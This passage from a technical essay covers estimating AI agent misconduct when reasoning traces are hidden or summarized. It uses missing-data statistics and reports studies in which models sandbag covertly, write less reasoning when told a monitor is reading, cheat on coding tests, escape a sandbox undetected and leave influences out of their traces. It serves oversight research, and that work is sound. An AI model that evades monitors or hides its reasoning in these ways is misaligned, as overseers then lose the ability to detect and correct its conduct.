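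METR found that when the strongest monitor failed without access to reasoning, the agent could usually do most of the side task in its reasoning. The actions in such a run contain very little evidence, so any monitor that reads a summary of the reasoning depends almost entirely on the summary mentioning the side task.

### Comparing both texts from the same run

A better experiment would give the same monitor the raw trace of a run and, separately, a summary of that trace. No published study appears to have done this for runs with known misconduct, with either commercial or open-weight models. Li and colleagues leave such comparisons to future work.

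*Value Leakage* (2026) compares raw and summarized reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 in an experiment on whether a model's values influence its answers. Claude Sonnet 5 scored each text for signs that Opus suspected it was being tested.

| Sign that the model suspected a test | Raw traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Weak | 53% | 29% |

On both measures, the rate in the summaries was a little over half the rate in the raw traces. This is the most direct published evidence that summaries lose the kind of remark an overseer looks for. However, these are overall rates for two groups of texts, so they do not show what happened to any one remark when the summarizer condensed it. Some of the extra signs in the raw traces may also be false alarms, because a longer text gives a judge more places to find a weak sign. The ratio may be different for misconduct, such as cheating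 or unauthorised access, than for suspecting a test.

Two other studies compare a trace with text that the reasoning model itself wrote for a reader. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that reasoning models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, often acknowledged a hint in their traces but left it out of their answers. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* tested whether reasoning in a model's visible output can substitute for its hidden reasoning. Across six models, the two differed in features such as backtracking, checking and self-talk, and for some models one or two features distinguished them with over 90% accuracy. Neither study tested a separate summarizer, but they suggest that self-correction and admissions are among the first things a model drops when it writes for an audience.

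The missing experiment would be easy to run on an open-weight model. Suppose researchers collect 100 runs with confirmed misconduct, summarize each trace, and set the monitor's threshold separately for raw traces and summaries so that both produce the same false-alarm rate. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Caught from the summary | Missed from the summary |
|---|---|---|
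| Caught from the raw trace | 52 | 28 |
| Missed from the raw trace | 3 | 17 |

The catch rate would be 80% with raw traces and 55% with summaries. Since the agent, the tasks and the runs are identical, only the text could explain the difference. The researchers could also read the 28 traces in the top right cell to see what the summaries had left out. An outsider would have to use a substitute for the provider's summarizer, which limits how far the result would generalize. Developers have their own summarizers and raw traces, so they could run the experiment without a substitute.

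### Correcting the misconduct rate

Suppose an overseer has only summaries, and a monitor flags 3% of them. Let q be this flagged share and p the true misconduct rate. Se is the monitor's sensitivity, another name for its catch rate, and Sp is its specificity, which is one minus its false-alarm rate. The flagged runs are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

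Solving for p gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The running example used the same equation to turn the action monitor's flags into a 5% misconduct rate. Here the two rates in the equation describe the summarizer and the monitor together. If the summarizer keeps 75% of the admissions and the monitor notices 80% of those, the combined sensitivity is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the summarizer keeps only 37.5%, the combined sensitivity is 0.3.

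With 3% of summaries flagged, the true misconduct rate depends heavily on both assumptions:

| | Specificity 0.98 | Specificity 0.99 | Specificity 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.6 | 1.7% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity 0.3 | 3.6% | 6.9% | 10.0% |

At a specificity of 0.99, halving the sensitivity doubles the estimate from 3.4% to 6.9%. Collecting more summaries would not help the overseer determine which figure is right. With 10,000 summaries, the 95% confidence intervals are 2.8% to 4.0% and 5.7% to 8.0%, which don't overlap. These intervals assume that sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. In practice, someone has to estimate both by reading the raw traces from a sample of runs, which adds uncertainty.

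Small errors in specificity matter because most runs involve no misconduct. If the monitor had the 5% false-alarm rate that METR used, it would flag about 5% of summaries even if there were no misconduct. If it flagged only 3%, the formula would give a negative misconduct rate. A negative estimate usually means the assumed false-alarm rate is wrong for these runs. The formula also becomes unreliable as Se + Sp approaches 1, because the monitor then flags runs with and without misconduct almost equally often.

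### When the summarizer changes

The correction works only while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose an overseer measures a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99. The provider then switches to a summarizer that drops more detail, which cuts sensitivity to 0.3. If the agent still misbehaves in 3.4% of runs, the share of flagged summaries falls from 3% to about 2%. An overseer who keeps using the old values would calculate a misconduct rate of 1.7% and wrongly conclude that misconduct had halved.

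Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. If a monitor flags 3% of one model's summaries and 2.5% of another's, the second model looks safer. But if the monitor's sensitivity is 0.6 for the first model and 0.3 for the second, and its specificity is 0.99 for both, the true rates are 3.4% and 5.2%.

A developer can check a new summarizer by running it on stored raw traces and comparing the monitor's verdicts on the old and new summaries. Customers don't have the raw traces, but they can repeat a fixed set of test tasks and watch for a sudden change in the share of flagged summaries. Such a change could come from a new summarizer or from an update to the agent. In either case, customers would need new runs with known outcomes to recalibrate the monitor.

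Missing summaries cause a cruder version of this problem. On OpenAI's forum, one user reported getting summaries for only about half of GPT-5's reasoning. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, another user reported that summaries had disappeared from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on July 9, 2026, although the API still returned them. A monitor has nothing to flag in an empty summary, so empty summaries belong with the missing data. If half of the summaries are empty and the overseer counts them as clean, a sensitivity of 0.6 falls to 0.3 without any change to the summarizer's instructions.

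### What one clean summary is worth

A customer investigating a particular run wants to know how much a clean summary, one the monitor did not flag, should reassure them. By Bayes' rule, a clean summary multiplies the odds of misconduct by (1 − Se) / Sp, and a flagged one multiplies them by Se / (1 − Sp), where Se is the monitor's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 5% before anyone looks at the summary, and specificity is 0.99.

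| | Chance of misconduct after a clean summary | Chance of misconduct after a flagged summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.6 | 2.1% | 76% |
| Sensitivity 0.3 | 3.6% | 61% |

A flag is strong evidence of misconduct in either case, because false alarms are rare. A clean summary is much weaker evidence, and with a sensitivity of 0.3 it barely lowers the estimated chance of misconduct. An overseer can therefore use summaries to choose which runs to investigate, but a clean summary is little reason to clear a run.

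A long run may come with dozens of summaries, but they are not independent evidence. A summarizer that leaves a certain kind of remark out of one summary will probably leave it out of the next, so ten clean summaries may be only slightly more reassuring than one. If they were treated as independent, and each multiplied the odds of misconduct by 0.4, ten clean summaries would wrongly reduce a 5% chance of misconduct to less than one in 100,000.

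## What a fully visible trace can leave out

Missing-data theory treats a value as known once an analyst can see it. Reasoning traces are less dependable, because an overseer can read a whole trace and still miss misconduct that the model did not write about. In the running example, the overseer found 60 cases of misconduct in 6,000 visible runs. If only 60% of the traces from runs with misconduct reveal it, the 6,000 runs contain 100 cases, including 40 that the overseer missed even though their traces were fully visible. The misconduct rate among visible runs is then 1.7% instead of 1%.

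The mention rate is the share of runs with misconduct whose raw traces reveal it. This rate limits the catch rate of any monitor that reads only traces, and summarizing the traces cannot raise that limit. A raw trace may not reveal misconduct because the model acted without putting its reasoning into words, or because training taught it to leave some reasoning out. The model may also write and act differently when it expects someone to read the trace. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of new models before release for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The tests found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

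### Reasoning without text

A transformer does a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, but for many problems that is enough to reach the answer without written reasoning. AISI measures the limit by having the model solve mathematics competition problems without writing out any working. It finds the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time, expressed as the number of minutes a strong student would need.

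OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports AISI's first estimate of Astra's no-CoT time horizon as 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, puts the December estimate at about 40 minutes for Astra and about 6 for the best of the earlier models. AISI had warned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* combines several rough methods and puts the figure between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even 8 minutes would be about twice AISI's figure for Sol.

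These figures are all for mathematics, and misconduct may need more or less thought. Editing a test so that faulty code passes probably takes very little, while a break-in that lasts several days takes a lot. Every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it, often without reasoning about it in the trace.

OpenAI also ran tests in which it knew whether a model had misbehaved, or whether something planted in the prompt had swayed the model's answers. A monitor that read only the traces did worse with Astra than with Sol, mostly because Astra's traces were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in others. For example, when a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, the trace contained reasons that looked independent of the opinion. Astra's wording was also milder.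 On coding tasks with no honest solution, it often described its workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol wrote more openly about bypassing the constraint.

An overseer should therefore count empty traces separately, even in runs where the full trace is visible, because treating them as clean is the same mistake as treating an empty summary as clean.

### What the reports about Astra's architecture established

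Part of the trend seems to come from ordinary progress. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without text when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts unseen text more accurately. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the link with perplexity and called on all leading developers to publish their own figures.

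Architecture became a public controversy in September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, processes the same text several times before it writes the next token. The argument from necessity relies on the network having a fixed number of layers, but each extra pass lets a looped model take more steps before it has to write anything down. With enough passes, it could do nearly all of its reasoning in activations that nobody knows how to read.

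*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that collects the reporting and the reactions to it, quotes a reply that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted about four hours after the story broke. He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's leading model of 2023. Some of the most alarmed researchers then softened their criticism. Tomek Korbak, a researcher then at OpenAI, said that the company attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to direct training pressure on the traces.

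*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes part of this explanation because the drop was larger than earlier trends would suggest. Pachocki's figure doesn't settle the dispute, because it only caps the number of steps the model can take per token, and a better-trained network may do much more with the same number of steps. Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement, since OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off. They have to trust OpenAI's claims about how much recurrence there is and how little effect it has.

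### Reasoning left out under training pressure

Suppose a developer penalizes a model for taking shortcuts during training, and the penalty also applies to what the model writes in its reasoning. The model can then improve its score either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them.

An overseer who counts only admissions can't tell whether a penalty made the model take fewer shortcuts or just admit to fewer. In an invented example, the model admits to shortcuts in 20% of runs before the penalty and 5% afterwards, while the share of runs with unmentioned shortcuts rises from 10% to 25%. The overseer would report a 75% improvement, although the model takes shortcuts in 30% of runs both before and after the penalty.

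OpenAI aims not to grade its models' traces during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, but it has graded some by accident. It concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. A developer's policy of not grading traces therefore does not guarantee that none were graded.

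Training pressure can hide reasoning only if the model can control what it writes in its trace. OpenAI calls this ability controllability and measures it by adding an instruction about the trace to an ordinary test problem. The instruction might require the trace to be all lowercase or forbid a relevant word. The score is the share of traces that comply.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on following instructions about how to reason. Many models wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. The accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, gives the example of an instruction to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions only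 5% of the time.

Six months later, Astra complied in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Sol managed 16.1% at that length, and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told the models to think about anything except the question. Astra filled its trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly. In AISI's own test, the figures were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. The models' control over their reasoning still weakens over long stretches, and 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models struggle to maintain it for tens of thousands of words.

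The evidence on what changes controllability has itself changed since March:

| Factor | Effect on the model's control of its trace |
|---|---|
| A larger model | Raises it, though less at the largest sizes |
| Longer reasoning | Lowers it |
| Reinforcement learning | Cut it more than tenfold in a small open-weight model, but raised it in Astra |
| Training on text written by models | Can raise it |
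| Telling the model that someone monitors its trace | Raised it slightly in the March tests |

The reversal on reinforcement learning matters most because developers are using more of it. In March, further training seemed likely to keep traces hard to control. By November, Pachocki and colleagues listed reinforcement learning among the factors that can make traces easier to control.

OpenAI also tested concealment directly, because a model that can obey an instruction about lowercase letters may still be unable to hide a plan. It told Astra and Sol to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the traces caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably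 catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly.

OpenAI had asked for this behaviour, so the result shows that Astra is capable of it but gives little evidence of how often Astra would do it unprompted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the same point about most of its evidence on evasion, and adds that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

Training can also make traces more monitorable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for writing traces that carry information about their own outputs. The method uses no monitor, so it avoids teaching a model to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three test models they tried. Each model's traces had previously become less monitorable, in one case through training against a monitor. It is still unknown whether the method would work on a frontier model with as much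 control over its trace as Astra has.

### Behaviour that changes when the model expects a reader

OpenAI also tested whether a model writes differently when it knows about a monitor. It set up a honeypot, a fake storage system used as bait, and told Astra to break in. When the prompt did not mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the traces caught every successful attack. The catch rate fell substantially when OpenAI added a message saying that a monitor could see the model's reasoning but not its actions, even though the message did not ask Astra to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings included no reasoning.

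In the sandbagging test, though, telling Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning made little difference unless OpenAI also told it to avoid detection. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, 凤凰网科技 reports.

A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every successful attack on the honeypot, but those attacks were conspicuous. Monitoring actions is a weaker safeguard when the misconduct is subtle or the monitor has no other evidence. In another AISI test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to take part in 64% of runs, so it escaped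 undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

If a model behaves differently when it knows its reasoning will be read, visible runs may not represent hidden ones, even when they are chosen at random. Suppose a developer randomly selects 6,000 of 10,000 runs for an auditor and tells the model in those runs that someone will read its reasoning. The model misbehaves in 1% of those runs and 5% of the others. The auditor finds 60 cases and reports a rate of 1%, but the hidden runs contain another 200, so the true overall rate is 2.6%.

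These traces are missing not at random by Rubin's definition, since 23% of the runs with misconduct are visible, compared with 61% of the runs without it. Unusually, visibility changes the behaviour, so the arrow in a causal graph goes from visibility (R) to behaviour (D). Reweighting the visible runs can't correct the estimate, because none of them shows how the agent acts when it expects no reader.

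The auditor would also find 60 cases if the agent misbehaved in 5% of all runs and the announcement changed only what the agent wrote. The 6,000 announced runs would then contain 300 cases, and the auditor would find 60 if the agent mentioned 20% of them. The agent would be just as dangerous in the runs the auditor reads, but the traces would show less of its misconduct. The honeypot test resembles this second scenario because OpenAI held the misconduct fixed by ordering the attack.

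The agent's belief about being read is what matters in both versions, and that belief may not match who actually reads the trace. If the developer draws the lottery after the runs have finished, and the agent cannot predict the result, then the agent has the same beliefs in visible and hidden runs, and the difference between them disappears. The traces may still omit things, because an agent that always expects a reader has reason to write carefully in every run.

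Safety tests have the same weakness if a model can recognize them. OpenAI asked Astra to make itself more or less monitorable on coding tasks that tempted it to cheat. Astra's cheating was caught less often when OpenAI asked for less monitorability, but not more often when OpenAI asked for more. A model could mislead an evaluator by writing normally in tests and saying less elsewhere, without needing to improve its traces during the tests.

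### Faithfulness and monitorability

A trace is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the model's behaviour. A behaviour is monitorable if a monitor can detect it from the evidence the monitor receives. Researchers often use faithfulness as a stand-in for monitorability, reasoning that a faithful trace is easier to monitor. Li and colleagues use two case studies on open-weight models to argue that evidence for either property does not establish the other.

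For the first, they gave DeepSeek-14B 200 pieces of code and asked whether each contained a security flaw. To look for evidence of faithfulness, they found a direction in the model's activations corresponding to the step where the trace identifies a flaw, and suppressed it. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases when they suppressed random directions. The step itself disappeared from the trace in 13 of the 27 cases where it had been present. This suggests that the reasoning in the trace had some connection to the verdict.

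A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each security analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. It matched the human label in 42% of the 59 test cases, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. For example, it wrongly accepted a claim that hidden null characters would cause a program to write past the end of its memory, although all the functions involved stop at the same character. Two human judges with the same information agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was difficult but possible.

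In the second study, Li and colleagues added a false hint to 398 multiple-choice questions that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. DeepSeek-14B gave the hinted answer to 112 of them. In a test with 11 changed answers and 11 unchanged ones, a monitor classified all 22 correctly. But seven attempts to locate the hint's influence inside the model failed, so the monitor's success does not establish whether the traces were faithful. Most of the traces mentioned the expert, but they may not have described the expert's influence accurately.

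Both samples are small. In the first study, the jury fell short of the simple baseline by about six cases out of 59, and the suppressed direction's effect on the verdict was borderline statistically significant. In the second, the monitor caught all 11 changed answers, which is compatible with a true catch rate as low as about 72%. The monitor also didn't need the trace. It had the correct answer, and a rule that compared this with the final answer would have scored just as well.

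The general argument holds despite these weaknesses because it requires only examples where one property could be present without the other. In practice, it helps diagnose failures. If a monitor misses misconduct because the trace omits it, a better monitor reading the same trace may not help. But if the trace contains the evidence and the monitor misjudges it, as the jury did with the null characters, a better monitor could fix the problem, while a more detailed trace might not.

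Li and colleagues accept that newer models may make better monitors, but argue that their success would still provide no evidence about whether the trace reflects the computation. Success would also be harder to verify, because once a monitor outperforms people, its agreement with human judges no longer shows that it is right. Researchers then need another way to check the monitor, such as running the exploit that a trace describes. Li and colleagues propose a reporting standard that would separate what researchers have tested from what they assume.

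### Tasks that need written reasoning

METR argued in August 2025 that an unfaithful trace is still informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. The model may give a false reason for its choice, but the steps it needed have to appear somewhere in the trace. *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) makes a similar case, and the monitors in its experiments performed perfectly or almost perfectly.

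OpenAI's tests of Astra support this view. OpenAI asked the model to secretly solve a mathematics problem while working on a software task and to hide the answer in its code. The problems were ones that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to the traces and the actions detected the mathematics every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning inside text about something else. However, the monitor had an advantage because it was instructed to look for irrelevant mathematics.

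*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that the written reasoning a harmful task requires may all look harmless. An agent planning a theft could use its trace to work out a timetable without writing down what the timetable was for. A monitor would then see every step that required text and still miss the purpose.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found a related failure in experiments. They gave the open-weight model Qwen3-8B patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning, so the trace could not be a justification for an answer the model already had.

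To measure the influence of one fact, such as the patient's sex, they removed it from the record and compared the results. Suppose the model is right in 500 of 1,000 attempts with the fact and 400 of 1,000 without it. If the other evidence accounts for at most 400 correct answers in either case, the fact must have influenced at least 100 of the 500, or 20%. In general, the minimum share is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

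where p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. The calculation gives a share for a group of traces and can't show which individual answers the fact influenced.

On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a record field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning traces almost never used either fact. When Bürger and colleagues added the fact only once the model had settled on an answer, sex had 7% of its full effect and the thyroxine field had 14%. Most of the influence therefore came through subtle, unacknowledged changes to the written reasoning.

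These were harmless diagnoses by small models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, and the method depends on a judgement about which influences a trace ought to mention. A model could also get a perfect score by listing every fact as important. But the result undermines the assumption that a trace will reveal an influence whenever the task requires writing. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become monitorable when the misconduct itself, and not just the task, requires a long stretch of reasoning, provided that training has not removed that reasoning from the traces and the model can't easily control what it writes. A planned cyberattack may require that much reasoning, but a bias that makes an agent slightly less careful when it reviews another copy of itself probably would not.

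## Estimating behaviour in hidden runs from visible ones

An overseer can count the misconduct found in visible runs but must estimate how often it occurred in hidden ones. If traces are missing at random, the overseer can give more weight to visible runs that resemble the hidden ones. Other methods allow visibility to depend on misconduct itself, but they need extra evidence that is hard to get. All of these methods assume that the verdicts on visible runs are correct. If the visible traces reveal only 60% of the misconduct in those runs, regardless of the task, the overseer must also divide the weighted estimate by 0.6.

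### Weighting the visible runs

*Teaching Missing Data Methodology to Undergraduates Using a Group-Based Project* introduces the idea with six students, two of whom have no recorded age. Each of the two has the same sex and year of study as a student with a recorded age. That student counts twice in the average age, once for herself and once for her classmate.

Inverse probability weighting extends this to any number of runs. The overseer first uses X, the facts recorded for every run, to estimate each run's chance of being visible. Statisticians call this chance the propensity score, written π(X). Each visible run then gets a weight of 1/π(X), so a run with a one-in-six chance of being visible stands for itself and five hidden runs. The estimated misconduct rate is

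p = Σ D/π(X) ÷ Σ 1/π(X)

where both sums run over the visible runs.

Suppose the 10,000 runs in the running example consist of 7,000 routine tasks and 3,000 high-privilege tasks, in which the agent can change live systems or user accounts.

| | Routine | High-privilege | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Visible runs | 5,500 | 500 | 6,000 |
| Visible runs with misconduct | 22 | 38 | 60 |
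| Chance of being visible | 79% | 17% | 60% |
| Weight of each visible run | 1.27 | 6 | |
| Weighted misconduct | 28 | 228 | 256 |

The weighted rate is 2.56%, compared with the naive 1%. The naive rate is too low because high-privilege tasks make up 30% of all runs but only 8% of the visible ones.

Stratification gives the same answer. The overseer calculates the misconduct rate for each type of task, 0.4% and 7.6%, and weights each rate by that type's share of all runs: 0.7 × 0.4% + 0.3 × 7.6% = 2.56%. The two methods differ when X contains too many details for every combination to have its own group. The overseer then has to estimate π(X) with a statistical model, and can either use the exact weights or sort the runs into a few bands with similar chances of being visible. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, note that five bands usually remove more than 90% of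 the selection bias if the model is right. Bands also prevent a few very large weights from dominating the result.

Weighting makes an estimate less precise. Most of the 256 weighted cases come from 38 actual ones, and each additional case in a visible high-privilege run would raise the estimate by 0.06 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9% to 3.3%, nearly three times as wide as the interval around the naive rate. The wider interval accounts only for chance, not for any differences between the hidden and visible runs that X leaves out.

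### Doubly robust estimators

The overseer could also predict misconduct directly. An outcome model, m(X), gives the expected misconduct rate for each kind of run, and the overseer averages its predictions over all 10,000. A doubly robust estimator combines this with weighting. It starts from the average prediction and adds a correction based on the model's errors in the n runs' visible part:

p = (1/n) Σ m(X) + (1/n) Σ (D − m(X)) / π(X)

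The first sum covers all n runs, and the second covers only the visible ones. The estimate is right on average if either m(X) or π(X) is right. The running example illustrates this with an overseer who ignores task type in one model or in both.

| Predicted misconduct, m(X) | Chance of being visible, π(X) | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every run | By task type | 1% | +1.56 points | 2.56% |
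| By task type | 60% for every run | 2.56% | 0 | 2.56% |
| 1% for every run | 60% for every run | 1% | 0 | 1% |

In practice both models are usually somewhat wrong. Kang and Schafer simulated this with a population whose true average was 210, where the half who responded averaged 200. Their two wrong models passed ordinary checks, and each model's fitted values correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct model. The table gives the results over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people.

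| Method, using wrong models | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Median size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | +5.1 | 12.1 | 2.8 |
| Stratification into five bands | −2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Outcome model alone | −0.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Doubly robust estimator | −21.0 | 157.2 | 5.3 |

The doubly robust estimator did worst, missing by more on average than the naive estimate, because a few respondents had estimated chances of responding close to zero and so received huge weights. Other doubly robust formulas can do better, and Kang and Schafer tested only one artificial population. Still, an overseer who models visibility using dozens of recorded details should check the largest weights before trusting the result.

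Researchers already use these estimators to evaluate AI systems when human judgements, rather than reasoning traces, are missing. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) combines a language model's ratings of every item with human ratings of some. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder case, in which raters differ from a system's eventual users and may refuse to rate sensitive content. In the paper's simulations, the doubly robust estimator kept its confidence intervals valid under more selection bias than did methods that assume ratings are missing completely at random.

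*The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) applied a similar correction to synthetic records of choices that AI agents make for people. In one scenario, the true value of the estimated quantity moved from 0.0065 to −0.104 while the visible records stayed identical. With about 100 audits chosen uniformly at random from 4,000 records, nominal 95% intervals still contained the true value 93.9% of the time. The auditor knew the chance of checking each record, having set it, but an overseer who depends on a developer's display policy has to estimate the chance that each record is shown.

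### The two conditions

Weighting, stratification and doubly robust estimation all require X to capture everything that links visibility to misconduct. In the running example, they assume that misconduct is as common in hidden high-privilege runs as in visible high-privilege runs, at 7.6%. Of the 196 estimated hidden cases, 190 depend on that assumption. If the developer also hides traces that mention passwords, and agents misbehave more often when they handle passwords, the overseer needs a record of which runs involved passwords.

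The estimate itself doesn't show when this condition fails. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, found the same problem in agents' logs. Theodoro used capture-recapture, a method for counting wildlife. If one log contains 80% of the actions in another, it probably contains about 80% of all actions, so the overlap between incomplete logs indicates how many actions are missing from all of them. In tests on a live system whose logging components were repeatedly shut down and restarted, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. In simulations where records of actions that left no mark on the system's final state were about a fifth more likely to disappear, the intervals barely widened, but only 18.7% of them contained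 the true number.

The second condition, called overlap or positivity, is that every kind of run has some chance of being visible. Suppose 300 of the hidden high-privilege runs involved passwords, and the developer never shows such traces. No visible run can represent these 300, and the weighting formula would divide by zero because their chance of being visible is zero. An overseer who recorded only the task type wouldn't notice the problem, because the formula would use other high-privilege runs to represent them. Recording more detail makes the first condition more plausible but can reveal that the second one fails.

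Weighted estimates become unreliable when some cases have a very small chance of being observed, even if none has zero chance. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed 9,780 loan applications to a German bank, which could observe repayment only for the applicants it accepted. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. One accepted applicant had a weight of 307, and the weighted sample held about as much information as 342 equally weighted applications. Excluding new customers would have reduced the largest weight to 50, but they were the people the bank most needed to learn about.

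### Carrying results over from another model

When a developer never shows any of a model's traces, every run of that model fails the overlap condition. An overseer might then borrow misconduct rates from an open-weight model, or from an older model whose traces were visible. Medical researchers call this transporting a result, for example from the patients in a trial to a different group. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) sets out formulas for it, and for misconduct the simplest becomes

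p(hidden model) = Σ P(D = 1 | X, visible model) × P(X | hidden model)

with the sum taken over the kinds of run. Suppose an open-weight model misbehaves in 0.4% of routine runs and 7.6% of high-privilege ones, and the hidden model's work is split equally between the two. The formula gives 4%. This is how often the open-weight model would misbehave if it did the hidden model's work. To apply it to the hidden model, the overseer must assume that both models misbehave equally often on each kind of task.

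*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) calls the medical version of this assumption strong and untestable. The overseer can't avoid this assumption by adding the model's identity to X, because no visible run comes from the hidden model. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) gives a medical parallel in which researchers who apply results from teaching hospitals to community clinics cannot adjust for the type of hospital, so they have to argue that it makes no difference once they have adjusted for everything else.

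That argument is harder to make for language models, because differences in training can change the behaviour in question. In OpenAI's sandbagging test, GPT-6 Astra hid most of its deliberate errors and GPT-5.6 Sol hid almost none, which shows that behaviour can change greatly between successive models from one company. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared matched open-weight models and found that a different reasoning pipeline could change how a trace misleads, even when the overall agreement between trace and computation changed little. A monitor's catch rate may therefore transfer no better than a misconduct rate does.

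An overseer can test part of the assumption by comparing how often the two models commit misconduct that is detectable from the logs alone, such as editing a forbidden file. If the rates differ, the overseer has a reason not to carry over the rates for other misconduct. Similar rates would be encouraging, but the models might still differ in how likely they are to do something that only a reasoning trace can reveal.

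### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s for data that are missing not at random, such as wages, which researchers see only for people who have jobs. Applied to traces, it allows for an unrecorded factor, such as how cautious a customer is, that affects both misconduct and visibility. It uses two equations:

R = 1 if γZ + u > 0

D = βX + e

Z contains X and at least one thing that shifts visibility but not behaviour, such as a provider's default display setting. The terms u and e stand for unrecorded influences, and the method assumes that they follow a joint normal distribution, with the variance of u set to 1. Among visible runs, the expected value of D is then

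E[D | X, Z, R = 1] = βX + κ × φ(γZ) / Φ(γZ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve, Φ is the area under it to the left of that point, and κ is the covariance of u and e. The fraction, called the inverse Mills ratio, is larger for runs that had less chance of being visible. The overseer first estimates γ from all runs, then calculates the ratio for each visible run and includes it in a regression of D on X. If κ is zero, the unrecorded influences on visibility cause no bias. This version treats D as a continuous quantity, so for a yes-or-no outcome analysts often fit a variant that models both probabilities jointly.

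Suppose a provider randomly assigns half its customers to a default that shows traces and the other half to a default that hides them, and customers can change the setting. In the first half, 80% of runs are visible, and 2% of those contain misconduct. In the second half, 30% are visible, and 1% of those do. Random assignment makes the true rate the same in both halves, provided that the setting does not affect behaviour. The lower visible rate in the second half therefore suggests that customers who choose to show traces have better-behaved agents. The inverse Mills ratios are 0.35 and 1.16, which gives

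2% = p + 0.35κ and 1% = p + 1.16κ

and so p is about 2.4%.
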